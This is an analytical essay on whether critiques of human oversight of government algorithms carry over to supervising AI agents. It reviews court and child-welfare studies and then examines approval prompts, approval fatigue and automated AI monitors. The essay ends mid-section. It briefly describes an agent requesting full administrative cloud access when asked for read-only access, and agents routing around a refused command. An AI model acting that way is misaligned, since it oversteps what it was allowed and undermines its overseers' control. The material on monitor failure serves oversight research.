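# Does the case against human oversight of algorithms apply to supervising frontier AI agents?

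## The critique and the job of supervising an agent

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person can check, correct or stop what the system does. Laws and official guidelines in many countries require it, especially for software that helps governments make decisions about people, such as whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or which families a child-welfare office investigates. Critics of these rules argue that the people overseeing the software seldom catch its mistakes, and that the requirement mostly makes a faulty system look safe. Their evidence comes from software that gives advice. AI companies now sell agents, which take actions themselves, and many of these also stop and wait for a person's approval.

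Suppose a developer gets such a request while using Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software on the developer's machine. The program has changed some code and is about to test it. It pauses and shows a box with the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and a question about whether to proceed. The developer can approve the command once; approve it and save a rule so that the program doesn't ask about it again, even in later sessions in the same project; approve it and switch to "auto mode", in which a second AI system does the checking; or say no. Saying no normally ends the turn, but if the developer adds a comment, the model receives it as the reason and continues working.

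Running tests is usually harmless, but a developer asked to approve `npm test` can't confirm that from the command alone. It runs whatever script the project's own files list under "test", and the agent may have edited those files ten minutes earlier. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the similar example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises any code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information a person needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself. So a developer can read the approval box with full attention, still approve something unseen, and be blamed if the result is bad.

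### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, developed the case against oversight rules for an earlier kind of software. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned two controversial kinds of American risk score, one for criminal justice and one for child welfare. Green uses "oversight" narrowly to mean a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm delivers a particular prediction or decision. This includes a judge considering a risk score, but not a citizens' panel debating whether courts should use risk scores.

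He sorted the documents by the key word in each. Twenty restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing, as Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, does. Fourteen emphasize that officials keep their discretion. The New Jersey courts, for example, wrote that the risk score they had adopted does not replace judges' discretion. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that the reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all other information relevant to the case.

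Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these documents ask of them. A ban on "solely" automated decisions fails almost by construction. Most high-stakes public algorithms already have a human making the final decision, so the ban never touches them, and where it does apply an agency can escape it by adding someone who rubber-stamps the output. Discretion is more appealing, but the research Green reviews, on judges, police officers and experimental subjects among others, mostly shows people following bad advice and overriding good advice. (He notes an exception, a child-welfare office whose staff did override many erroneous scores.)

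Green argues that each component of "meaningful" oversight has the same problem. Authority to disagree with the algorithm helps little if people disagree in the wrong cases. Explanations of the algorithm's output can raise people's trust in it even when the output is wrong. People also keep relying on automated advice after training and explicit instructions to verify it. Green thinks better design could help somewhat, for instance by making reviewers commit to a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. He doubts that it could help enough, because agencies justify adopting an algorithm by saying it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

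The second objection is that when the rules rely on a safeguard that does not work, policymakers who believe in it will permit systems they would otherwise have refused. Green's main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in the score but allowed it in sentencing, provided that judges used their discretion and did not let it determine the sentence. This condition reassured the court without changing COMPAS. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it may only accompany conclusions the judge would have reached anyway, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

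Human oversight can also shift blame from the people who deploy an algorithm to the people who use it. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false match from a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system blamed the officers' procedure, and so did the police chief, who said the investigation had failed, not the technology. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In Green's view, the people who chose to deploy such a system bear more of the responsibility than the detective who believed the match, and the official presence of a human in the process let them blame the officers instead.

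Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight rather than removing the human. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it must justify in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and show, through experiments with the people who would do the reviewing, that the proposed oversight works. The public or an elected body must then approve. Until such evidence exists, the default assumption should be that the oversight is ineffective. A good part of the critique is therefore conditional, since an agency that could show its reviewers catching most errors would have answered the first objection. But Green holds that even flawless reviewers would make a system that nobody should use look legitimate, and would still give its owners someone to blame.

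Most of Green's examples come from government, but he says much of the analysis applies beyond it. He addressed both companies and policymakers in an op-ed he co-wrote for *Slate*, excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*.

### Why the blame lands on the operator

Green's discussion of blame draws on the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that when the system fails, the nearest operator can end up taking the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

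One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away from the reactor. Backup pumps started automatically, as designed. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident much worse. The instruments made this mistake likely. The plant's managers had also known about clogging filters for some time and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission described systemic problems, but still wrote that the equipment was good enough that, without human failures, the incident would have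 been minor.

Elish does not think this happens every time. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. There the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the press took up the story, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the software. So a crumple zone is likeliest where an accident becomes news at once and the operator did something visible just before it. An approval click is a very visible thing to have done. (Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame, which can influence legal liability but are not the same thing.)

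### Four claims

Green and Elish make at least four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence. The claims fit together well enough that people tend to accept or reject them as a whole.

- The detection claim: reviewers miss most of the errors they are there to catch.
- The reassurance claim: a rule that requires a reviewer makes officials, customers or the public feel safer regardless.
- The adoption claim: because of that reassurance, organisations use bad systems that they would otherwise have rejected, or use them more widely.
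- The blame claim: when something goes wrong, responsibility falls on the reviewer and slides off the people who built or bought the system.

Experiments can test the detection claim directly, and Green has the most research to support it. The adoption claim is much harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the rule. Green supports it with the reasoning of courts and agencies, especially in *Loomis*, but does not measure how many agencies adopted an algorithm because a human would be checking it. That reasoning is decent evidence of how the promise of human oversight reassures judges, but rather thin evidence of how often it changes what gets deployed.

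Some of the claims could also be true while others are false. If reviewers were good at catching errors, the reassurance would be deserved and the adoption claim would be much less worrying, but an unlucky reviewer could still be blamed for the one error that got through. If reviewers missed nearly everything but nobody was relying on them, the rule would waste time and do little other harm.

### What there is to supervise

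An agent is an AI model with tools and a goal. The model reads the goal and the record of the work so far, then proposes a step, such as editing a file or running a command. The program around the model carries out the step and returns the result. This cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, without anyone specifying the steps. A frontier agent is built on one of the most capable models of its time. Most of what researchers know about supervising them comes from coding agents. For example, in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide what to let tools like Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI do.

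A risk score has no effect until a judge acts on it, but an agent's commands take effect when they run. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) observes that this gives the supervisor two things to check: the code the agent delivers and the actions it takes along the way. An agent could write a flawless program but copy a file of passwords to a public website while doing so.

Supervisors have several ways to go about it, which differ mainly in when the person gets to decide.

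| Form of supervision | When the person decides | What the person judges | What a refusal can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action approval | Before a step runs | One command or file change | That step |
| Plan approval | Before the work starts | The proposed course of work | The whole approach, if the plan reveals the problem |
| Watching, with power to interrupt | While the agent works | A stream of steps and results | Whatever has not yet run |
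| Review afterwards | When the work is done | The finished product and the logs | Use of the product, but not side effects |
| Shutdown | At any time | Signs that the agent or model is out of bounds | All further action by it |

People can also set rules in advance about what an agent may never do, or may do without asking. These rules determine how often a person has to be involved.

Action approval is the closest relative of the oversight that Green criticised. It was also Claude Code's original default: every file change and every shell command asked for permission, which, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* concedes, meant that nobody could start a large task and walk away. Each request poses a double question, since the developer has to judge what the command would do and also whether it belongs to the task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes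 an agent that had instructions to set up read-only access to billing data and reached for a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Nothing need be wrong with such a command as a command. Only someone who holds it up against the original request will see the problem. (In this instance an automated reviewer did.)

A refusal is also ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues recommend that these tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. Without that distinction, an agent that is refused one command may try to get the same result another way.

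Plan approval lets a supervisor judge an agent's approach directly, but the supervisor has to assess steps the agent hasn't taken yet. A plan to "run the tests and fix what fails" is unobjectionable but leaves nearly everything undecided.

Watching is harder to define, because it can mean anything from reading every line to glancing over occasionally. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer keeps three or four sessions going at once and checks in when he needs to, but returns to step-by-step review for work that touches other teams. This is a vendor's success story about one customer, but it fits the usage data that *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites, in which experienced Claude Code users switched on automatic approval more often than novices and also interrupted the agent more often. Someone who stops answering prompts may therefore still be supervising, and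 evidence about prompts alone could miss this.

In software, colleagues ordinarily review a change after it is written and before it joins the shared code. This review can be weaker when an agent wrote the change, because developers who find its unfamiliar code hard to read sometimes take a passing `npm test` as evidence that the code is correct, even though the agent may have written the tests.

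Shutdown can be anything from a developer ending one session with a keypress to a company withdrawing a model from all its customers. The person who decides whether to shut down may never have seen the action that caused the alarm.

### Two ways to fail, and two ways to count

A reviewer may approve a dangerous command for different reasons. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Green distinguishes errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the system raised no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows the system's advice against contrary evidence. A developer who approves full administrative control while the words "read-only" are still visible further up the screen has made an error of commission.

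The other reason is approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Boredom can cause it even in someone who doesn't trust the agent. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates it with two imaginary guards for the same coding agent. Guard A stops the agent to ask for human approval five times. Guard B asks hundreds of times, and by the three-hundredth harmless request the human is approving by habit and lets a malicious command through. The outcome is worse under Guard B even though it provides more oversight. This thought experiment doesn't show how fast real attention fades, but if it is even roughly right, requiring human approval for every action could make an agent less safe than requiring it rarely. Some users avoid the burden by switching the prompts off altogether, a setting that programmers call "YOLO mode".

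Detecting either failure in a reviewer requires the right measure. The override rate is the share of all outputs, right or wrong, that the reviewer changes or refuses. The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that the reviewer stops. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, 10 of them dangerous, to each of three reviewers.

| Reviewer | Commands refused | Dangerous ones among them | Override rate | Catch rate |
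|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 10 | 1% | 100% |
| Boris | 10 | 0 | 1% | 0% |
| Carla | 300 | 3 | 30% | 30% |

Ana and Boris have identical override rates, although Ana is perfect and Boris is useless. Carla looks the most vigilant of the three, but she has blocked 297 harmless commands and does no better than someone refusing 30% of commands at random.

A low override rate shows that a reviewer is missing most bad outputs only if bad outputs are much more common than overrides. Let *b* be the share of outputs that are bad, *c* the share of bad outputs that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of good outputs that the reviewer wrongly refuses. The override rate is then *bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*. The second term cannot be negative, so the catch rate *c* can be at most the override rate divided by *b*. The chief said the Detroit system was wrong 96% of the time, so an officer who rejected 3%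 of its matches could have caught at most about 3% of the false ones. If one in a thousand of an agent's commands is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses 3% of all commands might be catching all of the dangerous ones or none.

A high override rate doesn't prove good oversight either. European and British data protection guidance treats a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated, which in effect rewards disagreement. But Green argues that much of the documented disagreement made decisions worse.

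Published figures for agents need the same care. Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of action requests and 39% of plans, which are override rates. It also found that paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, which is a catch rate. Only the catch rate bears on the detection claim, and it is much harder to measure because somebody has to know beforehand, or work out later, which commands were dangerous.

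## What studies of welfare, credit and criminal-justice algorithms found

Summaries often merge three findings from research on people who review risk scores. Some reviewers accept wrong advice, some reject advice in the wrong cases or more readily for one race than for another, and some do better than the algorithm would have done alone. The distinction matters because more freedom to disagree might help reviewers who defer too much, but it will let those who disagree badly do more damage.

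Researchers need a catch rate to tell these reviewers apart, but risk scores seldom come with known errors. If the software rates a defendant as low-risk and police arrest him a month later, the score may still have been right, since some low-risk people get arrested. In Pennsylvania, a computer fault accidentally produced known errors.

### A fault at a child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call worker decides whether to "screen in" each report, which sends a social worker to visit the family, or screen it out. In August 2016 the county began showing the workers a score from 1 to 20, which a program calculates from records of the family's past contact with child welfare, the courts and health services. One of the two models behind the score estimates how likely the child is to end up living away from home.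 If that estimate reaches 18, the program labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who wants to screen it out needs a supervisor's approval.

For a time, some of the program's database queries wrongly returned zero, and some scores came out wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed and the correct scores. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so, but enough were wrong that the researchers could see how trained staff responded to bad scores in real cases, which nobody could ethically have tested on purpose.

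The workers handled scores that were too low very well. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. When social workers visited, they opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest. Reports that should have carried the mandatory label were about equally likely to lead to a visit whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

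Scores that were too high got past them more often. Below the top of the scale, workers screened in overestimated reports about as often as correctly scored ones. At the top, they screened in 66% of all reports with a mandatory label and 57% of those whose label was false. Their catch rate for false labels was therefore 43%, against an override rate of 34% for mandatory labels in general. So they could tell the difference, but not by a wide margin, and more than half of the false labels sent a social worker to somebody's door. (The call itself may have justified some of those visits. A "false" label here is one that the model would not have produced from correct records, and even a correct score can be wrong about the child.)

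The workers may also not have been "catching errors", since nothing in the study suggests that they noticed the fault. They listened to the call, could look up the family's records, and treated the score as one input to their judgment. The score did influence them. Once they had it, the screen-in rate for reports that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. But they still made the decision themselves, so a bad score did limited damage. It is much harder for a reviewer who sees only a finished output to find out what is wrong with it.

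*Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in child protection that compared workers' decisions made with and without access to a risk score. Access to the score reduced racial disparities in harm among children with low scores. This is good evidence about what a score adds to workers' judgement, but it doesn't test oversight, which would require comparing the decisions of workers who have the score with decisions based on the score alone.

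### Bail judges against their algorithm

Researchers can check bail decisions against what released defendants go on to do. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) did this for 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a recommendation to release or detain and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. Judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

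Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, because a judge who releases more people takes on riskier ones, however well she picks them. To measure the effect of a judge's discretion, they took the share of her released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, and subtracted the share who would have done so if the court had released the same number of people, chosen strictly by lowest risk score. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 20% of those miss court or are arrested again. If only 17% of the algorithm's 80% would have done so, her discretion raised the rate by three percentage points.

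Nobody can observe *A* directly, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, and there is no record of what they would have done outside. Lenders have the same gap in their data, since applicants they turn down never get the chance to default. Angelova and colleagues estimated *A* using the court's rota, which assigned judges to defendants more or less at random within a shift, so every judge saw a similar mix of people. The cases of judges who released nearly everybody below a given score show roughly how that whole group behaves when released, and the researchers extrapolated from the pattern across judges to a release rate of 100%.

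On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

These figures depend heavily on the extrapolation. If one makes only best-case and worst-case assumptions about the jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The estimates for individual judges are also too noisy to identify which judges belong in the top tenth. The results held under several other extrapolation methods, under several definitions of misconduct and for different groups of defendants, but the 2023 version is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

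The strong and weak judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar scores, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. As with Ana and Boris, the imaginary reviewers with identical override rates, an auditor could not have told them apart by counting overrides. Age, politics and years on the bench would not have distinguished them either, although the strong judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

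The strong and weak judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The weak judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings from the court's own staff. They also overreacted to irrelevant cases. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, a weak judge became much more likely to jail other defendants with low scores. In a survey, the weak judges placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race, and the strong judges on mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail.

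Green draws on two controlled experiments that he ran with Yiling Chen in 2019, one of them published as *Disparate Interactions*. Algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but when participants departed from the advice, they were typically wrong to do so, and they used it in racially biased ways. Angelova and colleagues' average result is therefore not peculiar to one city's judges. Their newer finding is that a tenth of the judges did better, which makes it hard to claim that people are inherently unable to do this job.

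### When an override is not a mistake

A scoring method based on misconduct assumes that the judge's only task is to prevent misconduct. This is true by law in that city's bail court. Sentencing judges have other things to consider, so a decision that looks like a prediction error may be deliberate.

Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s. The guidelines recommended diversion, a punishment other than jail or prison, for offenders who scored below a cutoff, but judges were free to ignore the recommendation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just below the cutoff with offenders just above it, who were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.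 Judges clearly paid attention to the recommendations, yet they diverted fewer than half of the offenders recommended for diversion.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the statewide effect by comparing eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the score was introduced. Judges had shifted jail and prison time from low scorers to high scorers, but the total stayed the same, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges seemed to use the score less over time.

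Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher risk scores, but courts have long been lenient with the young because they consider them less culpable. If judges had fully complied with the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants'. With judges using their discretion, it rose by 4. Sparing these defendants was a mistake as a prediction of reoffending, but it corrected for the score's omission of culpability. The published version of the study (2024) reports that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

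This weakens any argument that people are bad overseers because they override accurate predictions. Policymakers who keep a human in the process often say they want somebody to weigh what the algorithm omits, and Virginia's judges did that. Such discretion also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because principled exceptions and prejudice look the same in a table of overrides, and Virginia's judges showed both. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the score. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges there were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score.

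### Following a recommendation

The clearest evidence of deference comes from Kentucky, which changed the advice judges received but not the information behind it. After an arrest, a court officer describes the case to a judge by phone, and the judge decides within a few minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. The officer could also report whether a checklist of up to 24 points rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not demand money from anyone rated low or moderate. Judges could still demand it if they gave a reason, and "flight risk" was enough.

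In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) examined about 131,000 of these decisions from 2011 to 2013. After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got bail without a money condition jumped by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%. There was no similar change for high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. Albright reasons that the law should have had no effect if judges used the software only as a source of information, because they could already learn the risk level.

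Some of the jump may come from judges who had never asked for the risk level until the law required it as part of the call. Albright estimates that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other cases, she concludes that the recommendation by itself made lenient bail 30% to 40% more common in cases near the cutoff. The main weakness is that she has less than three months of comparable decisions from before the law, because the state had revised its checklist in March 2011. The paper was still under revision at a journal in December 2025.

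Albright explains this by arguing that the recommendation protected judges from blame. Judges can be blamed when someone they release without bail commits a crime, but no one finds out when they jail someone harmless, because a person in jail has no chance to prove them wrong. A recommendation to release reduces the blame for the visible mistake, since the judge can say that the legislature told her to do it. The data fit this explanation but do not measure blame, and Albright's direct evidence for it is anecdotal. In Milwaukee, for example, critics called for a district attorney's removal over the low bail set for a person who went on to kill, and they pointed out that the bail did not match the risk assessment.

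Virginia's separate score for sex offenders provides some support. It could recommend longer sentences for high scorers but not shorter ones for low scorers, yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover to be lenient. They call this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after a criminal featured in political attack ads in the 1980s.

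American bail judges do not simply rubber-stamp the software. Even in Kentucky, judges still required money bail from roughly half of the defendants for whom the law recommended against it. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) cites a federal court finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from their pretrial office's release recommendations up to 66% of the time.

Albright found that Kentucky's judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges had read "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. This accounted for only part of the racial gap that opened up after the law. De-Arteaga and colleagues, summarising a 2019 version of Albright's work, note that judges in whiter counties also complied more,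 which would have benefited white defendants even if every judge had treated both races alike. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers followed the score differently depending on the family's race in a way that added to existing disparities.

The Kentucky evidence doesn't show judges following *wrong* advice, since the legislature may well have been right about money bail. Showing that again requires cases where the advice is known to be wrong. Maryland's courts had some, because staff there sometimes miscalculated the sentence that the state's guidelines recommended. Bushway, Owens and Piehl used these errors in a 2012 study, which Albright cites as evidence that mistaken recommendations change real sentences. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that, for violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discount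 those that were mistakenly high. Allegheny's call workers were uneven in the opposite direction, resisting scores that were too low much better than scores that were too high. A single rate of errors caught would have hidden this unevenness in both places.

Police seem to defer more. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which officers judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. An officer checking a possible match in the street has a few seconds to compare faces and usually has no file to consult.

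### What the better reviewers had

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the conditions at the hotline, so their account of why oversight worked there rests on their analysis and on conversations with the county's staff. They emphasise that workers had access to independent information. The fault corrupted the numbers that went into the score, but workers could still open the underlying records, which held the correct history, and they had heard the caller. The strong bail judges also did better by drawing on facts the algorithm did not use. Angelova and colleagues review research on radiologists that fits this pattern. On average, an algorithm's predictions did not make radiologists more likely to reach a correct decision unless they also had contextual information about the patient.

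Independent information was not enough, however, because a reviewer also has to know which facts matter. The weak bail judges had the same reports as the strong ones but made worse decisions. The call workers already knew how to read the records because the county had trained them to make decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether people who start the job after the software arrives will do as well.

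Time and caseload differed too. The hotline study covers 11,802 reports, after the researchers excluded those with no score and those in which workers had no choice. That is no more than about two dozen a day for the whole county, and workers had time to look into the records. In the mid-Atlantic city, bail hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges usually decided from the report before the hearing began. Yet the best tenth of judges worked under the same pressure, so a typical judge might benefit less from more time than from better judgement about what to look for.

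The kind of error matters at least as much. If a score treats a family with a long history as if it had none, the worker can catch the error by opening the family's record. But nobody can look up on the day whether a defendant will stay out of trouble. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most studies of excessive trust in automation involve diagnosis, where a correct answer already exists, while most studies of excessive distrust involve forecasts. In forecasting, people tend to do worse than statistical models, and reviewers have little to check against. The Allegheny tool made forecasts, but its fault produced errors that workers could check, which may be a large part of why they did well.

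The hotline also showed workers a score without reasons. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or it might have satisfied the workers and kept them from opening the records. More recent research makes the second possibility look serious. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments, in which people relied more and more on systems that gave them direct answers. When the system later gave wrong guidance, this habit made people worse at spotting even obvious errors. He also cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance only in certain conditions, especially when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and the person has a real incentive to check. His article is a commentary without figures, so readers can't tell from it how large these effects are. But it is relevant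 to a weakness of nearly all the court studies, which compare decisions at one period and so provide little evidence of how years of mostly good advice affect a reviewer.

### How far the four claims hold up

The detection claim, that reviewers miss most of the errors they are there to catch, has the most support, though that support is less direct than one might expect. Only the Allegheny and Maryland studies involve outputs that somebody knew to be wrong, and in both, the reviewers caught one kind of error much better than the other. The bail studies support a slightly different conclusion, that most judges' changes made predictions worse. This is in some ways harsher, because a reviewer who overrides at random adds new errors, while one who misses every error only leaves the algorithm's mistakes in place.

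This evidence is also lopsided, because it comes mainly from American criminal courts and one county's hotline, and none of these studies followed loan officers. A lender loses money on a bad override, so its staff might be more careful than a judge whose wrongly jailed defendants never come to light. But having a stake in the result does not guarantee good overrides. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which hiring managers who often overrode an algorithm's recommendations ended up with worse hires.

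The reassurance claim rests on what officials have said, and these experiments do not test it. Allegheny's child-welfare department wrote that it expected few if any unintended harms from the score because workers were willing to use their discretion. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm only a "second opinion" for staff to review. Green treats both agencies' statements as examples of false comfort. In Allegheny the comfort was at least partly justified, as De-Arteaga and colleagues found, although the county could hardly have known that before the fault occurred.

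There is almost no evidence on the adoption claim. Testing it would require comparing agencies that had to promise human review with similar agencies that did not, and counting the algorithms each later bought. The studies here all start after an agency has bought an algorithm.

Albright's work complicates Elish's picture of an operator who absorbs the blame for a machine. If Albright is right, a judge who follows the recommendation passes some of the blame to whoever wrote it, and a judge who departs from it takes on more. Her evidence concerns the blame judges expect, which may differ from the blame they would get. Still, that expectation shapes the decisions they make by phone at night, and a rule that only gives reviewers the authority to disagree does not change it.

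## The theoretical argument: speed, volume, capability and other differences

None of the reviewers in those studies was supervising an agent, so whether the findings apply to supervising agents depends on why the reviewers failed. If bail judges do badly because they have five minutes and no way to check a forecast, their record is weak evidence about a developer who can take an hour and test a command before allowing it. But the developer has the same problem, and probably more severely, if the judges do badly because anyone's attention drifts after a long run of good advice.

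Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to compare the two jobs. They argue that a person can reliably reduce the risks of an automated system only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, so that her intervention changes what happens; epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough to see the risk and what would avert it; self-control, which includes keeping her attention on the job; and fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. These conditions come from philosophical work on moral responsibility, not from experiments, and words like "enough" are imprecise. But they distinguish causes of failure that a single rate of missed errors would combine.

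| Condition | Judge or call worker with a risk score | Person approving an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Nothing happens until she decides | A refusal prevents the step, provided the agent stopped to ask |
| Epistemic access | A case file or a caller's account, separate from the score | The command, the agent's description of it, and her own memory of what she asked for |
| Self-control | A few minutes or more for each case | Perhaps hundreds of requests a day, nearly all harmless |
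| Fitting intentions | May fear blame for departing from the score | Usually wants the task finished |

Sterz and colleagues also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are what make someone morally responsible for an outcome. On that view, a developer who had no way to tell that a command was dangerous is not responsible for the damage, even if she clicked "approve". This sharpens Elish's point about crumple zones, because most of the conditions that make a reviewer ineffective also make it unfair to blame her.

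### Speed

An agent can issue commands faster than anyone can read them, so a person who is only watching will often see a dangerous command after it has run. Bainbridge (1983) described a similar problem in automated industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*. She noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, whereas someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information. She thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that unfold within seconds. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

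Action approval avoids this particular problem because the agent waits, so a dangerous command does no harm before someone approves it. But waiting slows the agent down, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that effective oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works on its own. Speed therefore takes causal power away from people who watch the agent. People who approve its actions keep that power but come under pressure to answer quickly, approve in bulk or switch the prompts off.

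### Volume: a worked example

Suppose a company's coding agents together take 1,000 actions an hour, one of them dangerous, and the company requires a person to spend 30 seconds reading each action. (These numbers are invented.) Each hour of the agents' work therefore takes eight hours and twenty minutes to read, so the company needs more than eight people reading without a break. Each of them will see a dangerous action about once in an eight-hour day. Thirty seconds is also too short to find out what a command such as `npm test` will run.

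Few companies would pay for that, so this one adds an automated reviewer, a second AI system that checks every action and passes only the suspicious ones to a person. In this example, the reviewer flags 90% of dangerous actions and 5% of safe ones.

| Each hour | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions taken | 1 | 999 | 1,000 |
| Flagged for a person to read | 0.9 | about 50 | about 51 |
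| Allowed without a person | 0.1 | about 949 | about 949 |

Fewer than 2% of the flags are real. Let *b* be the share of actions that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous actions that the automated reviewer flags, and *q* the share of safe actions that it flags. The share of flags that are real is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*q*). Safe actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so even a small *q* can make most flags false. Even if the automated reviewer caught every dangerous action, 98% of its flags would still be false. At its original detection rate, it could flag only about one safe action in 1,100 for half of its flags to be real.

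The company has still gained a lot, because the reading now takes about 25 minutes per hour of work and one person can do it. But that person cannot raise the catch rate above 90%, since she never sees the dangerous actions that the automated reviewer allowed. If the system blocked everything it flagged, it would stop 90% of the dangerous actions along with about 50 harmless ones an hour. Her job is to approve the harmless ones, and each dangerous action she approves by mistake lowers the catch rate. If she approves 30% of the dangerous actions that were flagged, the overall rate falls to 63%.

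Even the 90% may be optimistic. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that an AI checker may share the failings of the AI it checks, so that verification appears to work while the errors common to both go undetected. An automated reviewer built on the same model as the agent might miss the same dangers as the agent, and a test made up of dangers that people had thought of wouldn't reveal this.

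### What rare danger does to attention

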